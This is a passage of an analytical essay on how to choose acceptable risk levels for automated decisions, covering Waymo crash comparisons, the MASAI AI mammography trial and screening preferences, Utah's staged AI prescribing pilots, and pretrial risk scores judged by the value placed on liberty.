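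Waymo thus exceeds the survey figure of four to five times as safe for injuries, but not for police-reportable crashes as a whole. The count of 3 serious crashes is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. Even if the true expected number were nearly 9, the top of the usual 95% range for a count of 3, the rate would still be less than a sixth of the human rate. The survey figure refers to deaths, however, and Waymo's mileage is still too low to compare deaths alone. Even if nobody had died in all 271.3 million miles, the data would barely show parity with the national death rate. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need almost five more years to reach 1.25 billion.

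How much safer self-driving cars appear depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It includes drunk and distracted drivers because it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. This baseline suits RAND's question of whether the cars save lives, but not Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, which excludes drunk and distracted driving.

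In other safety research, Waymo uses a more demanding model of a human driver, one who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". But it has not produced a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Britain's tenth principle calls for this kind of human data. Unless someone finds a way to estimate those miles, regulators will have to rely on simulations and driving tests to make the comparison. The department cited earlier Waymo results as evidence that current self-driving cars outperform the average driver, but cautioned that the results came from one operator and might not apply to other companies or to Britain.

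Estimates of how much safer Waymo's cars are in San Francisco vary widely with the data used, which matters to anyone choosing a numerical target for the city. IIHS found its smallest improvement there, a 35% reduction compared with 76% in Phoenix. In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The two measure different things, and Streetsblog USA notes that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If many minor human crashes in San Francisco are never reported to the police, human drivers will look safer than they are, and the measured gap between them and Waymo's cars will shrink.

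Quartz (2026) reports other objections from analysts, who say that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance and that the most catastrophic crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. IIHS called for better federal monitoring of automated vehicles, and its researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Streetsblog USA objects that human drivers are far too low a standard for safety. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety officials, has the opposite complaint. Its chief executive says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the toll of human driving. Both complaints can be fair, since a city could adopt the cars because they are safer than today's drivers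 and still require them to keep improving.

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using its own approval guidelines and a formal safety case. It uses the crash data afterwards as a check, and does not present the comparison with human drivers as proof that the cars are safe enough. The developer therefore decides what level of risk is reasonable, a role that participants in the British workshops wanted to give to government.

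## Breast cancer screening: weighing missed cancers against false alarms

AI-assisted breast screening has been tested in a controlled experiment, whereas self-driving cars were carrying passengers before anyone had compared them with human drivers in this way. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers each method missed. Even with these results, a health service still has to decide how many healthy women it is acceptable to alarm to find one more cancer.

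### How AI reads mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms, so nearly all the images show no cancer. In many countries two readers, usually radiologists, examine each image independently, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. If the readers suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for more tests.

Most recalls are false alarms. Australia's programme recalls about 500 of every 10,000 women it screens for further tests, and about 60 of them have cancer, according to *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025). The other 440 may go through anxiety and invasive tests even though they don't have cancer. Mammogram readers also miss some cancers, and some tumours grow quickly after a clear result. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening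 rounds an interval cancer.

Programmes turned to AI partly because double reading takes up a lot of radiologists' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week. A typical AI system gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious areas. Programmes can use the score to decide how many radiologists should read the examination, use the AI as an extra reader that can send a case to the meeting, or replace one or both radiologists with it.

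Developers first tested these systems on stored images from women whose later health they already knew. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then checked whether the system had marked the right place. Such a study can show that the AI detected something the readers had missed, but not whether a busy radiologist would have believed the mark and recalled the woman. Since all 429 women had cancer, their images alone also cannot show how often the system would raise false alarms in healthy women.

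*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on stored Norwegian images. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so all the improvement was on cancers that radiologists had already caught without help. The paper suggests that the accuracy of AI alone may be nearing a plateau, and that the remaining problem is how to combine it with radiologists.

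### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested one such combination. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, split them evenly between two groups, and left 19 out of the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists in this group also saw the AI's marks.

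The researchers published the results in stages. The recall and false alarm figures below come from the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later detection figures.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
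| Women recalled (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. This is strong evidence because random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between the two groups explains the result.

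For interval cancers, the trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the researchers wanted to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with standard screening. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its non-inferiority test but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* nevertheless reported that it "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

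The 20% margin is a judgement about acceptable risk, though it looks like a purely statistical choice. At the control group's rate, it would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women before the researchers called AI reading inferior. A reader who thinks that is too many, even in return for a 44% cut in workload, could accept all the data and still reject the conclusion.

AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Higher sensitivity does not rule out overdiagnosis. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%),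 so an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as any other.

The European panel thought overdiagnosis was an unlikely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those confined to where they began. Both findings are reassuring, but a small invasive cancer can still grow slowly. The next screening round would be a better test, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up then.

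### How many false alarms is one cancer worth?

The interim MASAI figures imply roughly one additional false alarm for each additional cancer found, a trade-off almost everyone would accept. Many systems will involve a harder trade-off, because a more sensitive setting usually gives more healthy women false alarms.

Net benefit is a way of comparing systems that makes the exchange explicit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed it in 2006 for judging prediction models. For a group of *n* people, it is

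TP/*n* − *w* × FP/*n*

where TP (true positives) is the number of cancers found and FP (false positives) the number of false alarms. The weight *w* is the value of avoiding one false alarm relative to finding one cancer. If *w* is 0.02, avoiding 50 false alarms is worth as much as finding one cancer.

Take an invented example. Per 1,000 women, system A finds 6 cancers with 30 false alarms, and system B finds 7 with 55. B is better when

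7 − 55*w* > 6 − 30*w*

which simplifies to 1 > 25*w*, or *w* < 0.04. B is therefore better only if finding one more cancer is worth more than 25 false alarms. With a *w* of 0.02, A has a net benefit of 5.4 per 1,000 women and B has 5.9. With a *w* of 0.1, A has 3.0 and B only 1.5. The systems and their test results are the same in both calculations, and only the value judgement has changed. (The weight also fixes a cut-off under the rule for cardiac arrest calls: if one cancer is worth 25 false alarms, recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 1 in 26.)

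A test set can supply four of the numbers in this comparison but not *w*, and existing practice gives little guidance on it. Australia's programme has about 7 false alarms for each cancer it finds, and the control group in MASAI had about 3, but the two populations differ. These figures are also averages, whereas judging B requires the number of false alarms for each additional cancer found, which is usually much higher.

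The formula also gives every detected cancer the same value. If half of the additional cancers B found were overdiagnosed, there would be 50 false alarms and one course of needless treatment for each woman it helped. The formula also omits reading workload, although reducing it is one of the main reasons for using AI.

### Asking women to choose

Researchers can estimate a weight like *w* with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. The researchers infer how much a false alarm matters to people from which features they give up to get others, so people don't have to state it themselves.

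The usual analysis gives each feature a preference weight and adds the weights to get a score for each option. If *d* is the difference between the scores of two options, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A computer then looks for the weights that best predict people's choices. The ratio of two weights is a trade-off rate, which shows how much of one feature people would give up for another.

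Pearce and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such experiment on AI among people eligible for breast screening. They recruited 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 through an online panel. Each answered ten questions, two of which checked attention and consistency. Every question offered two imaginary screening programmes that differed in:

- the role of the AI
- its accuracy compared with radiologists
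- who owned it
- how well its training data represented women
- how the programme used their data
- the waiting time for results

Because screening in Australia is free, the study measured trade-offs in days spent waiting for results. Each additional day had a weight of −0.030. Replacing one of two specialists with AI had a weight of −0.300, compared with keeping two specialists who could both see the AI's results. Dividing −0.300 by −0.030 gives 10, so on average people would accept the replacement if results came 10 days sooner. Resistance to the replacement is weaker than the 10-day figure may suggest, because a difference of 0.300 means that only about 57% would choose the two specialists if the programmes were otherwise the same.

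Respondents would accept AI as triage only if results came 21 days sooner, and AI alone only if they came 39 days sooner. The current wait is 14 days, so faster results could not be enough to make either change acceptable. Respondents also cared about who owned the algorithm, which accuracy tests don't measure. They would wait 28 days longer to have one owned by the Australian health department instead of a foreign company that profits from it.

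The Australian survey's poor result for triage concerned a different arrangement from MASAI's. In the survey, triage meant that no specialist would look at the images of women at very low risk. MASAI also used AI to sort examinations, but at least one radiologist read every one, which is closer to the survey option with the 10-day penalty.

Pearce and colleagues also found that these averages combine three groups with different preferences. About 40% cared mostly about accuracy, and whether the AI worked alone made no significant difference to their choices. Another 42% were averse to AI, and their weights imply that they would accept AI alone only if results came more than 100 days sooner. The remaining 18% had strong concerns about ownership and about which women the training data represented. Taken literally, this last group's weights imply a preference for less accurate AI, which suggests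 that the model did not fit them well. A programme based on the average trade-off rate would suit few people in any of the groups.

How long people would wait for greater accuracy is also uncertain. Pearce and colleagues say people would wait another week for a 5% improvement, but the weights they report (0.022 per percentage point and 0.030 per day) imply a little under four days.

Screening services have a practical reason to care about these preferences, which may affect how many women attend. Among respondents who had been screened before, the model predicted 5.3% lower uptake if AI replaced one reader instead of assisting two. It predicted 21.9% lower uptake if the programme introduced AI at its current accuracy, which the researchers took to be better than 62% of radiologists, instead of waiting until it was better than all of them. A fall that large would cancel out the gain in MASAI.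 If 781 women came instead of 1,000, and AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, the programme would find 5 cancers, as many as before. But these predictions are based on hypothetical choices, and Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of real trials of AI screening.

The experiment does not provide *w*, because it described accuracy only as better than some percentage of radiologists. That spared respondents from learning about sensitivity and specificity, but it combined missed cancers and false alarms into one measure. To estimate *w*, a survey would have to vary the two separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that each additional cancer found per 1,000 women had a weight of 0.50 and each additional false alarm a weight of −0.01. Then *w* would be 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, and system B would be preferable.

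### Accuracy and oversight before speed

A choice experiment records quick, private answers to questions that its designers wrote. The research company Ipsos and the Health Foundation, a British charity, instead used deliberative research to find out what the public wants from the regulation of AI in health care. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in September for a national commission advising Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator.

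Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops with 78 participants who broadly reflected the UK population. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports 75 participants. The research took place in March and April 2026 in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, partly online. Experts briefed the participants, who then discussed real uses of AI, approaches to regulation, and how to trade off aims such as accuracy, speed and equity.

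Accuracy was their highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be in a real-world setting with enough time. This standard is demanding because clinicians often lack that time, and it resembles the "careful and competent driver" standard in British law. They also wanted human oversight, particularly for diagnosis, and continuous monitoring of tools in use. They valued speed as a way to reduce waiting lists, but only after accuracy and oversight were assured. They would accept lighter rules for administrative tasks.

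The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), an earlier survey of 8,000 members of the UK public, found similar views. Of those surveyed, 70% thought having a human check an AI tool's outputs was more important than people getting test results as quickly as possible. They preferred having a lot of evidence that tools work to having the tools quickly, by 72% to 28%. They split evenly on whether accuracy or being able to explain the results was more important.

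These findings show a regulator how people rank their priorities, but not how much of one they would give up for another. Someone who ranks a human check above speed has not said whether the check is worth a delay of one day or six months. Delay is also a health risk if a cancer grows in the meantime. "Accuracy" again covers both missed cancers and false alarms, so people who all rank it first could still disagree about whether system A or system B is more accurate.

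Members of the commission, which was drafting the advice, helped to design the research, could observe the in-person discussions, and received the findings before publication. On 10 September 2026 the commission recommended a staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new AI tools, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The commission can only advise, and the government is due to respond (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

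### Whose preferences should count?

A woman whose cancer the readers missed will probably set *w* very low, because she would accept almost any number of false alarms to have it found, while a woman who had an unnecessary biopsy may set it higher. Taxpayers, who pay for the radiologists, might put most weight on the saved reading time, which could go to other patients. In the Health Foundation's survey, 80% of NHS staff supported AI in patient care, compared with 54% of the public. Staff know more about how care works, but they also stand to gain from a lighter workload.

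The whole population that the programme invites probably has the best claim to set *w*. Before her mammogram, each woman risks both a missed cancer and a false alarm, so she is weighing two risks to herself, unlike a pedestrian who bears the risk of someone else's robotaxi ride. Taxpayers have a fair say over how much to spend on screening, but not over how bad a false alarm is for the woman who has one. The invited population should include women who stay away. In the Australian sample, 32% had never been screened, and those respondents were the most likely to refuse a programme with AI.

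A common objection is that most of these women have never had a false alarm and so misjudge what one is like. The Australian data give this some support, since only 22% of respondents had ever been recalled and only 16% already knew roughly how many women are recalled and how few of them have cancer. The survey gave everyone these figures, but people can't learn from figures what it is like to wait a week for a biopsy result.

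It is less clear whether people underrate the fear a false alarm causes or overrate how long it lasts. Experience also biases judgment, because a woman who has had a false alarm knows that it ended well but seldom knows what a missed cancer is like. Just 5% of the sample had ever had breast cancer, so almost nobody could compare the two errors if doing so required having experienced both.

Researchers could test the objection by estimating *w* separately for women who have and have not had a false alarm. If both groups valued a cancer at well above 25 false alarms, their disagreement would not affect the choice between A and B. If one group's value were above 25 and the other's below, the groups would favour different options, and the programme might do better to let women choose between a more and a less sensitive reading.

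### Utah's first 100 patients

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI issues prescriptions for acne, with less physician review as the number of patients grows. The company, Nolla Health, says the pilot is the first authorised by a US state regulator in which AI issues initial prescriptions (Leib, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

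The company describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the system escalated.

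To move up a stage, the system must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

A hundred patients is a reasonable number for testing agreement. A system that agreed with physicians only 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. But agreement is a limited measure, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may approve something she would not have prescribed herself. It would be better to have her decide before she looks. Under the 95% target, choosing a slightly weaker cream also counts the same as missing a dangerous allergy.

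Results from 100 patients provide very little evidence about serious harm. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without a serious event, and 0.6%, or 1 in 167, after 500. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, Utah would need about 3,000 consecutive patients without a serious event. The company calls acne "well understood, low risk", and the argument for safety has to rest mostly on this prior knowledge about the condition and its treatments.

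Random sampling in the third stage will not reliably catch rare faults either. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 2 of them contained the same dangerous error, a 10% sample would have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only after a patient has been harmed and has reported it.

Utah had already used stages like these for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the review dropped to a sample of about 10%. The larger number may make sense, since drugs for chronic conditions can do more harm than acne treatments. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that no incident in that pilot was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is some evidence for proceeding in stages, but Doctronic's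 system does a different job.

Others disputed who should judge this evidence. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that the pilot's stages lead from continuous human review to occasional review.

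The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's acne agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for 12 months but states that this is not an endorsement. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm. The liability term gives the company a reason to avoid harm and lets injured patients bring a claim, but it is not evidence that the AI prescribes well.

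A comparison group, as in MASAI, would provide better evidence. Some of Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, and others would have gone untreated. Agreement rates and a count of serious events do not show whether either group's skin got better.

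## Pretrial detention: what predicted risk could justify jail?

A woman who gets a mammogram risks a false alarm for her own benefit, but when a judge jails a defendant before trial to prevent a crime, the defendant bears that risk for the benefit of other people. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* reports that almost 500,000 people are awaiting trial in American jails on any given day. Many are there because they could not pay bail, the money a court requires for their release. Judges in many places now consult a statistical risk score to help decide whom to release.

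In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention for dangerousness, reasoning that the government's interest in safety can outweigh an individual's interest in liberty. It did not say how to compare the two. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, law professors Stevenson and Mayson knew of no statute or court that had set a numerical probability of crime over a defined period as the threshold for detention.

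### What a risk score predicts

The most common American tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, such as past convictions and missed court dates. Its developers, funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, used about 750,000 past cases to work out how many points each fact should add. The PSA turns the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for converting these into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to different release conditions in different counties.

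To validate such a tool, researchers take defendants who were released before trial and count how many with each score were accused of a new crime. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) did this for 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. Of the people with the lowest score for new crime, 8% were arrested or charged again before their cases ended, compared with 40% of those with the highest. Violence was harder to predict. Of the 1,388 people with a violence flag, 12.7% faced a new accusation of violence, compared with 4.7% of the rest. Because the unflagged group was so much larger, only about 28% of the people who later faced such an accusation had been flagged.

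A common summary of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who offended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and the PSA had 0.68 for new crime and 0.58 for violence.

These rates can't show what the people judges kept in jail would have done if released. Severson and colleagues meant to include only released defendants, but their table lists just 83% of the sample as released, so the rates among people who were free may be somewhat higher. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Some offenders are never caught, and if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, Black defendants will get inflated scores. Race was missing for 65% of the New Mexico sample, too much to test whether the tool works equally well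 for different groups.

Judges often see a label such as "high risk" instead of a percentage, so somebody has to decide how high the predicted risk must be to get that label. The New Mexico figures show that this choice matters a great deal.

| Lowest score called "high risk" | People with the label | New arrest or charge | No new arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 772 (7% of all) | 312 (40%) | 460 |
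| 5 | 1,639 (15%) | 607 (37%) | 1,032 |
| 4 | 3,579 (33%) | 1,152 (32%) | 2,427 |

Lowering the cut-off from 6 to 4 would correctly flag 840 more people who faced a new arrest or charge, but also wrongly flag 1,967 more who did not. As with the cut-off for cardiac arrest calls, the data cannot show whether that trade-off is a good one.

The "high risk" label can also mislead about the kind of crime. The law professor Christopher Slobogin writes in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023) that many jurisdictions treat a score of 5 or 6 as high risk. He cites another study in which about 5% of defendants with those scores were charged with a new violent crime. For violent felonies of the three most serious degrees, the rates were at most 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.5%.

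### Pricing a day in jail

Stevenson and Mayson asked what level of risk would satisfy the test in *Salerno* if courts took it literally. On their reading, detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and since the law forbids punishment before trial, the detainee's suffering must count in full. Economists usually measure such harms in money, for example by asking what people would pay to lower the local crime rate. But a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson therefore asked people to compare jail with crime directly, a method they call relative harm valuation.

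Stevenson described the online survey in the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime, so that both were vivid to them. Then they chose between options such as a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. Anyone who picked the month in jail was offered a longer term in the next question, perhaps a year. Finally, respondents stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault.

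Stevenson asked respondents only about going to jail or being victimised themselves. She thought that if she had asked about "George" going to jail and "Maria" being burgled, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about his suffering. The design borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that just principles are those a rational person would choose without knowing her own place in society.

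The median respondent judged one day in jail to be as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The answers differed little by race, gender or social class. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by Mayson and Stevenson in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample.

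### The break-even rule

These exchange rates give a minimum standard for detention. If *D* days in jail are as bad as one victimisation, then each day does 1/*D* as much harm as the crime, and *d* days do *d*/*D* as much. Holding someone for *d* days therefore does more good than harm only if it prevents, on average, at least

*d*/*D*

victimisations.

| Crime | Days in jail judged equally bad (*D*) | Crimes that 30 days in jail must prevent (30/*D*) |
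|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 | 10 |
| Serious assault | 30 | 1 |

If a defendant would commit at most one crime while free, the expected number of crimes that jail prevents equals the probability that the defendant would commit one. Jailing a defendant for two weeks would then require roughly a 50% chance of a serious assault in those two weeks, and jailing them for a month would require certainty. A court that was certain a defendant would commit a burglary tomorrow could jail them for one day.

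If the risk is spread evenly over time, changing the length of detention does not make the test easier to pass, because doubling the stay doubles both the crimes prevented and the harm to the detainee. The test is whether the person, if released, would commit serious assaults at an average rate of one a month.

No group that the tools identify comes close to that risk. In validation data for COMPAS, another widely used tool, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, which by the median answer would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. The monthly risk was only slightly higher for the flagged defendants in New Mexico. Over an average of about 115 days at liberty, 12.7% of them were accused of a violent offence, which is 3.3% a month, or one accusation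 for every 30 people.

The gap could remain even if some of these estimates were far off. For a month in jail to break even at the COMPAS rate, people would have to consider one assault as bad as 1,200 days in jail, or more than three years. The median answer was 30 days. Unreported crime alone wouldn't close the gap. If, hypothetically, only one violent crime in four led to an arrest, the monthly rate would rise to 10%, still a tenth of what the rule requires. These calculations also treat every violent offence as a serious assault, which the New Mexico felony figures suggest is far too pessimistic.

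The calculation leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, which is its most important gap. Stevenson and Mayson did not expect the survey to work for these crimes, since most people would presumably accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. Even a small chance of murder could therefore justify detention. If one murder were as bad as 40 years in jail, a month's detention would break even at a murder probability of about 0.2%, or 1 in 490. Stevenson and Mayson reply that a court could assume some value for these crimes and apply the same method, and that the facts of a case may reveal a serious danger. That seems right for a man who has bought a gun and told his wife he will use it. The PSA would not help much to identify him, because it counts past offences and does not consider threats.

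### Can people compare jail with crime?

Most respondents had to imagine at least one of the two experiences, and they may have imagined it inaccurately. Stevenson and Mayson respond that personal experience made almost no difference to the medians. This is only partly reassuring, because the people they counted as having experience included some who had it only through a loved one, and someone whose brother spent a night in jail may know little more about jail than anyone else.

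The law professors Bambauer and Roth (2021) provide independent evidence. They used nearly the same method to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the crimes, and they also found a strong aversion to being locked up. But women in their survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, all four scholars acknowledge that the method misses harm to families and neighbourhoods, and that it is unclear whose perceptions should count most. The article also equates a robbery with one day in jail rather than three. That threefold difference is small compared with a factor of 40, but it is a reason not to write these exchange rates into a statute.

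The use of the median is another weak point. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's harm, so it normally needs a mean, and a minority who greatly dread assault could raise the mean a lot. Suppose 90 of 100 people said an assault was as bad as 30 days in jail and 10 said it was as bad as ten years. The median would be 30 days, but the mean would be 392. Stevenson and Mayson had reason to prefer the median, since one careless answer of a thousand years could badly distort the mean. Still, even 392 days is only about a third of the 1,200 needed to justify detaining the top COMPAS group for a month.

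The rule also assumes that every day in jail is equally bad. The first few days may be worse than the rest if the person loses a job as a result. In *Jail as Injunction*, Gold lists lost work, lost housing and lost custody of children among the harms that courts ignore, and adds that detention makes defendants more likely to commit crimes later. Any such crimes should be subtracted from the number that detention prevents, which makes the break-even point even harder to reach.

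### Should a defendant's liberty be traded at all?

Many people reject the calculation because they think the state may never jail a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson reply that governments already do this and courts allow it, and say that their own aim is to work out what existing law implies, not to endorse it. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues for a distinct right to pretrial liberty and denies that it conflicts with public safety, because neglecting that right has itself led to more crime. If she is right about the consequences, much detention fails even the cost-benefit test, because it takes away liberty without making the public safer.

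The opposite objection is that an arrested person's suffering should count for less than an innocent victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that judges and lawmakers already think this way, and that this explains why jails are so full. To justify a month in jail for the highest-risk COMPAS group, a court would have to give a detainee's suffering a fortieth of the weight of a victim's, which is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Yet Stevenson and Mayson admit that giving it somewhat less weight seems fair when, for example, the detainee has credibly threatened a particular person, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

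The presumption of innocence matters in practice because some people are jailed by mistake. Of 40 people jailed for a month because of a top COMPAS score, about 39 would not have been arrested for violence in that time. Jailing them makes it impossible to learn which 39, so they cannot prove the error on appeal, and a state that wanted to compensate them would have to pay all 40. Mistaken releases are much more visible. A defendant who commits a serious crime after release may be in the newspapers, and Stevenson says that in extreme cases the judge can lose her job. Judges therefore have a personal reason to prefer mistaken detention to mistaken release.

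Slobogin thinks a ban on pretrial detention is politically hopeless, so he proposes a compromise. Judges would jail people only if a well-validated tool rated them high risk, and would have to follow the tool except in unusual cases. He argues that prolonged detention should require a risk approaching the level of certainty police need for an arrest (probable cause), which judges in one survey put at about 45% on average. He also cites a survey in which participants wanted at least a 60% chance of reoffending before allowing detention. Under the cut-off rule, a 60% threshold implies that detaining someone needlessly is one and a half times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends.

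These thresholds are much lower than Stevenson and Mayson's, and they count any reoffending, not only serious assault. Even so, the top-scoring group in New Mexico, at 40%, is slightly below the 45% threshold and well below the 60% one. So scholars on both sides of the debate over whether judges should follow the scores agree that most defendants should be released.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

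Accurate risk scores would reduce detention only if judges changed their decisions. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier practices. Kentucky's Supreme Court had told them that nothing in its guidelines limited their discretion. Slobogin puts the overall change in the release rate at only about 4%. One likely reason for the difference is that some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have posted it and been released anyway.

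Early reports were more favorable. Kentucky switched to the PSA in July 2013, and a year later the Arnold Foundation, which funded the tool, published *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014). The foundation credited the courts with cutting crime among released defendants by close to 15% while releasing more defendants. Six months was too short to show whether judges would keep using the tool, and without a comparison group nobody could separate its effect from other changes. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

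A randomised trial separates the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one that Kosuke Imai, a political scientist and statistician, ran with colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). At the first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the tool's recommendation.

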